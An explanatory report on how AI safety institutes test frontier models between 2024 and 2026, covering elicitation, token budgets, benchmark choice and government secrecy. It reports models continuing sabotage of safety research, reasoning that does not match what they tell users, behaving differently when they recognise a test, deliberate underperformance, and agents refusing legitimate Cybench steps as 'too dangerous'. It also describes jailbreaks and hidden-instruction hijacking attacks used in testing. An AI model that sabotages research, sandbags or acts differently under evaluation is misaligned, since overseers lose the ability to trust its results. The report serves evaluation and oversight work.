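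The auditor's instructions can also distort the result. When Souly and colleagues told the auditor to look for misbehaviour, it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. In one case it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of teaching, and some models refused to help. The testers then ran versions without that instruction. An equivalent change in a test of ability would probably have counted as good elicitation.

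When an auditor goes back to an earlier point in a conversation, the awareness rate depends on how the abandoned conversations are counted. Suppose the target mentions a test in its first two conversations, the auditor abandons both, and the third goes smoothly. The awareness rate is 0% if only the last conversation counts, 100% if any mention counts, and 67% if the rate is averaged over all three conversations. Souly and colleagues record all three measures, and readers given only one figure need to know which measure it uses.

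### No spontaneous sabotage in 297 scenarios

UK AISI published a larger version of this study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, in April 2026. It describes 297 scenarios in which the model works on a research task without human help. The institute found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models. The grading model flagged some runs, but human reviewers attributed these flags to grading errors.

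If each scenario ran once and the runs were independent, zero cases of sabotage in 297 would rule out a true rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model that sabotaged one task in 1,000 would have a 74% chance (0.999^297) of completing the test without sabotaging anything, and an AI company might give such a model thousands of research tasks a week. The scenarios also resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than 297 independent runs would provide.

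Refusals further weaken the evidence from a clean result, because a model that declines a task cannot sabotage it. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused in the earlier study. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did in April, so their clean results are stronger evidence.

The April study added a continuation test. A separate model writes a record of an assistant that has begun to sabotage its research. The testers cut the record off at various points, and the model under test continues from there. The model can report and correct the problem or carry on with the sabotage. This resembles the 2024 method in which a tester moved a stuck agent past an obstacle, except that the testers can start every model from exactly the same point.

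UK AISI repeated the test in June for Mythos 5. The table shows how often each model actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | not tested | 1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
| Mythos 5 | not tested | 14% |

These percentages apply only once sabotage has begun, and no model began it unprompted in either round, so they are not forecasts of how often the models would sabotage research. UK AISI thinks they are still useful because, in a company that uses several models, one may take over work that another has started. A model that continues sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the test doesn't cover, but the institute doesn't know whether this is so.

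Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2% in two months. In June, UK AISI tested the released version of the model instead of a pre-release one and used new methods to make the simulation more realistic. Either change could have caused the fall. For the same reason, Mythos 5's 14% is best compared with the other June results, but Mythos 5 was a pre-release version, so the difference between pre-release and released versions remains.

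When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about it, the model's reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases in April and 68% in June. The rate was 69% for Mythos 5, and 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in April. These percentages are probably based on few cases, since the models seldom continued the sabotage, but the gap is large and UK AISI couldn't explain it.

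### What test awareness does to a clean result

A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it. Let q be the share of runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, r_T its rate of sabotage in those runs, and r_D its rate when it believes the work is real. The test measures

q × r_T + (1 − q) × r_D

but the company that uses the model needs to know r_D. Suppose the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so that r_T is zero, and suspects one in 80% of runs. Only about 59 of the 297 runs then provide any evidence about r_D, and finding no sabotage in 59 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 5%. If the model suspects a test every time, the clean result puts no limit on r_D.

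Nobody can measure q directly, so UK AISI uses two substitutes. The simpler one is how often the model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. In the early study, the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did this in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Mythos 5's rates were zero in the main sabotage test and 1.3% in the continuation test, mainly due to the new methods for making the simulation realistic.

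The other substitute is whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The testers show it one record from real use and one from a simulation, and ask it to pick the simulation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When Souly and colleagues based the simulations on ordinary coding tasks from the institute's own work, the best model reached 62%. In a similar comparison in June 2026, Mythos 5 reached 84%, Opus 4.8 78%, Mythos Preview 72% and Opus 4.7 60%. The new methods hardly changed these results.

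None of the models in the June round mentioned tests often, but Mythos 5 was the best at recognising them. The rarity of its mentions is therefore poor evidence that it believed the situation was real, and UK AISI says there is some evidence that models can act on their awareness of a test without mentioning it. But a model that can spot a simulation when asked doesn't necessarily look for one while it works. The true value of q could be almost anything between these two extremes.

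A more realistic simulation helps only with clues in the surroundings, such as a file that looks invented. The task itself can also reveal the test, because few real users ask a model to change its successor's values. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion may be harmless if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use. The test would then still predict what the model does. That argument doesn't cover a model that waits to misbehave until it is confident it won't get caught. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says its methods might miss such a model.

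A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. UK AISI has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, which is one reason the EU Code requires providers to minimise deception during tests.

### Less time before release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, for approved partners only, without giving UK AISI access beforehand, although it had given access to similar US organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision caused concern in the UK government and at UK AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The same month, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to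 let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. That request may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's decision, because any testing before the launch would have taken place by the end of August.

An executive order from June had already set out a plan for US agencies to have a model for up to 30 days before organisations outside the government receive it (Claims Journal's *Trump Administration to Ask AI Firms to Voluntarily Submit Models* (2026)). Read literally, that would mean UK AISI receives the model only after the US agencies have had it. If the developer kept its launch date, the institute would have only the remaining time before launch for testing.

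The open part of a test would suffer most, since staff can't prepare it in advance. The test of Fable 5's safeguards shows how much a few days can change the result. Within hours, UK AISI's team had found a way to get answers to single harmful questions about cyber attacks. After about two more days, the team sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. When Anthropic released the model, testing was still going on and the team could not yet reliably get it to carry out long attacks from start to finish.

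A report written after the first few hours of testing would have described a weakness limited to single questions. UK AISI called its findings interim results from a "compressed testing window". It warned that the time it took did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during testing.

Some behaviour may not appear in any short test. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis of Anthropic's risk documents, notes that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only once the company's staff were using it under monitoring. Longer access would catch some of this behaviour because testers would have time for longer tasks.

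Testing after release can make up for some of the lost time, but testers may have less access. UK AISI's new methods for realistic simulations relied on a private connection to Anthropic's models that gave the probabilities of the words they produced. The institute also had the full chain of thought of the Claude models it tested for sabotage, but not that of GPT-5. Ordinary customers don't get this kind of access. Some models, such as Mythos 5.1, are available only to approved partners, so the institute would need the developer's agreement to test them at all.

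## US testing in 2025 and 2026

CAISI, the US centre, publishes detailed reports on open-weight Chinese models. The reports list the benchmarks it ran, the agent it used and the number of tokens it allowed. It also tests American models before release, often with their safeguards reduced, but has published almost nothing about this testing since the joint tests of 2024. The published tests are easier to check, but they use much the same set-up for every model. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished tests involve much stronger elicitation.

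### A test suite chosen in advance

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek had reported that the model performed roughly as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

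The table shows six of the nine scores. The last column gives the scores of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 39% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
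| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; mostly private tasks) | 79% | 63% | 46% | not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the first three tests. All four models scored at least 90% on the last two, which leaves little room for a gap. DeepSeek could also have trained its model on material resembling the public tests, which is harder to do with private ones. CAISI's agent may also have suited the model badly. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

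DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to include in its own report, whereas CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and didn't select tests by their results. Selecting benchmarks by their results can make one model look better than an equally capable one. If chance decides which of two equally capable models scores higher on each of 16 benchmarks, each developer has a 96% chance of leading on at least five, and could publish only five of those.

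An advance commitment doesn't stop an evaluator from picking tests on which it expects a model to do badly. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since NIST describes CAISI's mission as including "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of older DeepSeek models described five of the nine benchmarks, but apparently not the three on which DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind. CAISI may well have had good reasons to add harder tests, because the older ones no longer separated the best models. Publishing a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation would remove the doubt.

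The suite had changed again by July. The GLM-5.2 report leaves out ARC-AGI-2, adds a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench and doesn't mention an advance commitment.

### How far a million weighted tokens goes

CAISI limited each run to 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and to 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. It calculates them as follows:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × total input

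Output is the text the model writes. New input is text the model receives for the first time, and total input also includes that text every time the scaffold resends it. The weights resemble commercial prices. At the rates in CAISI's report, new input to GPT-5.4 mini costs 17% as much as output, and input stored from an earlier step costs 1.7% as much as output.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, a tool returns 2,000, and the scaffold resends the whole record, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The agent would use up 500,000 weighted tokens after a little over 100 steps and 1 million after a little over 150, so doubling the budget allows only about 50% more steps. A scaffold that shortened its record of earlier steps could take many more steps on the same budget.

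By the end of the longer run, the model would have processed more than 35 million tokens, counting repeated input. Comparing CAISI's limit of 1 million tokens with UK AISI's limit of 100 million therefore requires knowing how each institute counts repeated input.

At DeepSeek's prices, the 150-step run would cost less than $2 if the provider cached the repeated text. Almost any attacker could afford a longer run, or hundreds of them, so a failure within CAISI's limit is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

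### What one standard agent can miss

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 with the standard agent in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The agent runs much the same simple loop as the one in the 2024 joint tests. CAISI kept the agent and budgets the same across models so that it could compare them, but an attacker who has chosen DeepSeek V4 would look for the set-up that suits that model best.

The way CAISI combines scores makes this problem hard to see. It uses a formula from educational testing, in which θ is a model's ability, δ is a task's difficulty, and the chance of success is

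p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. CAISI rescales θ so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 got 999 points and DeepSeek V4 got 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time.

The formula has no term for how well the agent suits the model. If DeepSeek V4 fails some tasks because it handles this agent's tools badly, its θ falls just as it would if the model were less capable. The margin of error, 28 points either way, doesn't include this effect. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* test described earlier, one open-weight model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with two others. A penalty of that size would explain between a third and a half of DeepSeek V4's 16-point gap behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

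CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. This was a sensible way to find errors in the servers or the model's settings, but it couldn't show whether the agent suited the model, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

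An unsuitable agent probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek V4's results. CAISI lists agent budgets only for the hacking and software tests, but the model was also well behind on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tasks and thought its set-up probably underestimated such models slightly, because it hadn't tailored its elicitation to them.

### Exceptions for GLM-5.2

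CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but its hacking ability was closer to that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026. A single figure for how far Chinese models lag behind American ones would therefore have understated GLM-5.2's ability in hacking, where the danger is clearest.

In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 match those in the May report, so CAISI apparently didn't rerun these models with the new prompt. Following Z.ai's advice was good elicitation, but it made the comparison less even. GLM-5.2's largest lead over DeepSeek V4 on any of the three mathematics tests is about two points, and the prompt could account for all of that lead.

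For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted its agent to match the benchmark's official version and allowed 300 messages per task. The benchmark contains 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and models score points for each stage of an attack they complete. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%.

CAISI tested the American models without their developers' usual filters, but didn't remove the refusals trained into them. It didn't remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals either, although anyone who downloads the model can try to. Those refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking score, because the model never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It did refuse most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber attacks, so a test that used only those requests would have made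 its safeguards look far more effective than they were.

The most open-ended part of the report concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. CAISI used practice scenarios to pick the best of 31 public attacks for each model, then scored the attacks on separate scenarios. None worked on GLM-5.2, so these attacks alone would have given it a perfect score. CAISI also ran an automated search that kept trying new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. However, the search covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, while the public attacks covered four tasks and three routes.

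### Testing American models out of public view

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that were renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. They cover research and testing before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, only a few of which were public. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

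Developers often lend CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but the announcement doesn't specify how often they remove filters and how often they remove trained refusals. It also gives no details of the scaffolds, the number of attempts, the time available or any fine-tuning. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements later in May, without explanation.

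The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave agencies other than CAISI the leading role in cyber testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

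Under the order, testing and access work as follows:

1. A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
3. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
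4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a licensing requirement. The 30-day period is a maximum, and there is no minimum. A US test that used all 30 days would get roughly the minimum time that the EU Code gives as an example for most tests, which is 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days.

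The order doesn't mention elicitation, but if the first assessment elicits too little of a dangerous model's capability, the model can score below the threshold and the 30 days of access may never follow. UK AISI estimated that a larger token budget could raise a model's success rate on its cyber tasks from 5% to 30%. If the threshold were 20%, the government would examine that model further only if the first assessment had used the larger budget.

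The framework might set rules for this, but the public can't see them. A White House official said the government completed it by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it. In early November, the White House's cyber office refused to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement between the two sides in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

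### Which reports stopped in June

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and CAISI would continue its internal tests. The order itself contains no instruction to stop publishing. On 26 June US Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross asking him to let CAISI publish where possible (Budd, 2026). Neither Gizmodo nor Budd identifies a specific report that officials blocked.

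CAISI's later publications give a better idea of what the halt covered. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes a company valuation from 17 July, so CAISI must have released or revised it after that. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI published a third report, on GLM-5.3, on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

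Reports on Chinese models therefore stopped for a few weeks. NIST's list of CAISI's publications apparently contains no full evaluation of an American model after the 2024 joint tests, so a halt to publishing such evaluations would have made little visible difference.

Results on propaganda and censorship disappeared from CAISI's reports on Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The GLM-5.2 report has no results of this kind. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the party, complained in August that CAISI no longer published them, and pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to do this research and publish it "as appropriate".

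In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), ABC News said on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, since the GLM-5.3 report had appeared less than two months earlier. NIST's list now also includes a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Control of the centre had also become less clear by November. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. The centre has had no permanent director since July. Critics fear the White House could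 alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money. Its annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's, limits how many experts it can hire for the open part of a test.

### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

Keeping test tasks secret prevents developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident, so the tests stay useful for later models. Secrecy can also keep dangerous information from attackers. If a report explained which scaffold turned a model into a capable hacker, they could do the same. Developers who trust the government to keep the results confidential may also be more willing to give it access to a model without safeguards.

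The first of these reasons justifies hiding the tasks but not the scores or the set-up. For PortBench, CAISI already keeps the tasks private but publishes the scores, the agent and the token budget. NIST uses a similar approach in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, which tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test for dangerous abilities. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* says testing would begin that summer and continue in four phases.

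The argument about helping attackers is stronger, but it doesn't explain what the US government publishes. CAISI's September report drew attention to the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and nobody can withdraw. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A general statement about the abilities of an unreleased American model should be less dangerous to publish, because an attacker would have more trouble getting hold of the model. Confidentiality towards American developers probably better explains the difference in what the government publishes.

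The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the elicitation or repeat the result. When results are public, readers can find even small discrepancies and ask about them. For example, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own report that month, and doesn't explain the difference. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so its lead over GLM-5.2 is either 8 points or nearly 11. If a broken tool lowered a model's score in a classified test, nobody outside the government could find the fault, and the low score would be falsely reassuring.

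The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 also includes details of the testing, without which readers would probably trust the model's overall cyber rating too much. The institutes gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes call the assessment preliminary. They say that they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and that the overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone.

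CAISI has itself encouraged other evaluators to be open about their methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in early 2026 and said that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility were "only beginning to emerge". Budd's letter argues that publishing findings helps other researchers and AI companies with their own work.

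The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. As a compromise, it proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

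This would be a clear improvement if the assessors could read the logs, rerun the test and try a second agent. However, they would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. The review would also take time and money, and with only 30 days of access it could leave less time for elicitation unless the assessors worked alongside the testers. The public would still have to take the result on trust. Publishing the type of agent, the token budget and the number of attempts would at least let outsiders judge how hard the testers had tried, without revealing any of the tasks.

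## Designing a test with a fixed part and an open part

A team can run a fixed test and then, in an open part, have experts work on some of the tasks the model failed. This gives the team both a repeatable score and a fair idea of what an attacker might achieve. Published guidance supports most of these steps, though each document covers only some of them. The fixed part needs as much care as the open part, because even government institutes have got different scores from the same model on the same easy questions.

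### How hard it is to repeat a fixed test

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. The scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

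The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways, and they allowed different amounts of reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so most of the errors in its first result came from the test. The UK's score of 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the US score.

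On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK used basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tailoring its instructions to the benchmark, and got 82.7. Debugging can't close this gap, because it comes from how much effort each institute put into its prompts. A protocol that specifies only the model and the benchmark leaves each institute to decide most of the set-up.

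The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its second exercise in early 2025, using 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Speakers of those languages found errors in the automated scoring.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. The three participants agreed on a starting set-up, then changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues report that most changes had little measurable effect, though the margins of error were wide even with ten runs per task.

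Temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, was an exception. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut model E's score on InterCode by about 39% and hardly affected model F's. But model F also ran with two other limits on randomness that model E lacked, so the two set-ups differed even at the same temperature. The results section names E as the sensitive model, but the key findings and the web summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, name F, so a team that read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

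The tasks also had faults. One prompt referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, which made four of ten attempts fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's.

### How much of elicitation can be standardised

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025 and published its first best-practice guide in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers always score outputs in the same way. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, because a prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what the model could do with a better one. The guide leaves agents, red-teaming and studies of human uplift to other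 documents, so it covers little of the open part.

It builds on draft guidance that CAISI released for comment in January 2026. That draft is also about automated benchmarks, which CAISI acknowledges can't serve every purpose.

AISI's elicitation protocol covers more of the search. It standardises how staff design and report experiments. They need a baseline and a pilot study, and they record failed ideas so that colleagues don't repeat them. But the institute treats the more creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" and has a working group to coordinate them.

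METR (2024) tries to standardise more, with elicitation guidelines that include rules for which failures to fix and when to stop. Testers finish by declaring that another team probably couldn't do much better. METR described its recommendations as "reasoned guesses" and hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that covers AI systems of every kind, instead has each organisation design its own assessment in four stages.

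Testers can standardise the scoring and the record of what they tried, and guidance documents on elicitation are largely consistent on this. They differ on the search for methods that raise the score. METR's approach is the most useful to a regulator because a second team can check the first team's declaration by trying to beat its score. However, this check comes after the test and may take nearly as much work.

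### Name the attacker and freeze the core

The team first decides whose abilities the test should match, as the EU Code requires. AISI's protocol distinguishes attackers by elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. The team can turn these into a budget of staff hours, expertise and tokens. Matching the test to a weak attacker takes fewer resources and represents more people, while matching it to a strong one reduces the chance of missing a danger.

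METR's (2024) example protocol sets a minimum token budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a task takes a professional five hours at €80 an hour, the model gets at least €800 worth of tokens. Long tasks therefore get a larger budget than short ones, which a single cap doesn't allow. The team should also write down which score would change its decision. If the team switches to a weaker attacker after seeing the first results, it is fitting the test to the answer it wants.

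The next step is to freeze the core: the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts, the budgets and the method for extracting answers from replies. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, much as UK AISI practised it in 2024. *PREP-Eval* sets out a protocol for this. It was written by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU AI Office.

Whether to freeze the agent too is harder to decide. As in the institutes' own tests, using a standard agent may understate some models' abilities, while tuning the agent for each model can make comparisons unfair. In a test of risk, unfair comparisons probably matter less than understated abilities. The team can fix the tuning rules in advance, including the hours and practice tasks allowed, and also run a standard agent for comparison with earlier models.

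Before the main run, someone should confirm that each task can be solved in the test environment with the tools provided. A colleague who didn't write the protocol should then run a few tasks from the written instructions alone. If the colleague gets a different score, the instructions probably leave out something important, as they did for GSM8K.

METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the team can't bring out an ability that it knows is there, a low score on a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

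### Tune the agent on separate tasks

The team now improves the agent on tasks that won't count towards the score. NAAIMES lists tuning on the scored tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate groups: two to five tasks for staff to study by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

NAAIMES calls these shares a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks in a group usually matters more than the percentage. A team that wanted 40 scored tasks would need between 133 and 200 in total. That is realistic for multiple-choice questions but very expensive for simulated computer networks.

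METR's cheaper arrangement is to tune the agent on public tasks and score the model on private ones. However, the model may have seen the public tasks in training, or they may differ too much from the private tasks for the tuning to carry over. A much higher score on the public tasks than on the private ones suggests a problem. METR would then try an agent less closely tuned to the public tasks, to see whether the tuning has lowered the score on the private ones.

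Tuning has no natural end, so the team needs a stopping rule. Under METR's rule, testers first fix every trivial fault. They can then stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. The rule is easy to audit, but five is an arbitrary number, and an attacker could solve the sixth type of failure.

If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the team should continue testing or report the result as a lower bound. To check whether they are rising, the team needs to measure the score at several token limits, because hitting one limit doesn't show that a higher one would raise the score. In the July 2025 exercise, model E hit its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million produced almost no extra successes because the agent was mostly repeating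 itself.

### Run the core and read the failures

After the run, the team sorts the failures. METR distinguishes three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a broken tool, a wrongly formatted answer or a refusal. Testers correct them even at this late stage, by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point. Testers try to reduce them on the practice tasks but leave them alone in the final run.
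- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on long tasks. Testers can either treat these like spurious failures or deal with them only during practice.

Excluding or rerunning attempts that failed because of a software bug keeps the bug from counting as a lack of ability, but it also lets people who know the score decide which failures to excuse. METR limits this discretion by requiring that these decisions never lower the total score. That rule is sensible when the concern is that a company wants a low score, but it can make comparisons between models unfair. Elicitation at this level also takes a lot of work, though METR thinks a small, experienced team could do it within a month.

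Refusals are easy to miss. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a Cybench run in which an agent performed unexpectedly poorly. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but found only a few of the cases, because models refuse in many ways. A team that had relied on the search would have counted some refusals as inability. Staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR helped write the paper, so this problem is familiar to all three organisations.

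They also recommend sampling successful runs, especially suspiciously short ones, because the model may have found an unintended shortcut. If a failed run has no written explanation, the team probably hasn't finished this step.

Whether a task counts as failed also depends on how often the model tried it. In the July 2025 exercise, 49% of the InterCode tasks were ones that model E solved in some attempts and failed in others. For model F, the figure was 57%. With one attempt per task, many of those results would have depended on chance.

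### Probe a random sample of the failures

Experts now work on some of the failed tasks, either the most promising ones or a random sample. Picking the promising tasks will probably produce more successes per day, but the success rate won't apply to the tasks the experts passed over. With a random sample, the team can estimate the success rate for all the failed tasks. A team with enough time can do both and leave the hand-picked tasks out of the estimate.

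Each task needs its own limit on expert hours and tokens, because otherwise the first few tasks may use up the whole budget. If the limit is very low, the model will fail nearly every task and testers will learn little about it. If most of the successes come just before the limit, the limit was probably too low.

The team also has to decide in advance what help experts can give. The natural rule is to allow anything the chosen attacker could supply. If an expert reveals part of a solution that the attacker wouldn't know, the team should log this and not count the task as solved.

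Extra attempts can look like good elicitation. If the original agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an expert who makes five more attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^5), even if none of the expert's changes help. Running the original agent five more times on the same tasks would show how much of the gain is luck. Lucky successes still count as danger because an attacker can benefit from them too, but running more attempts in the fixed part of the test would have found them more cheaply than using an expert.

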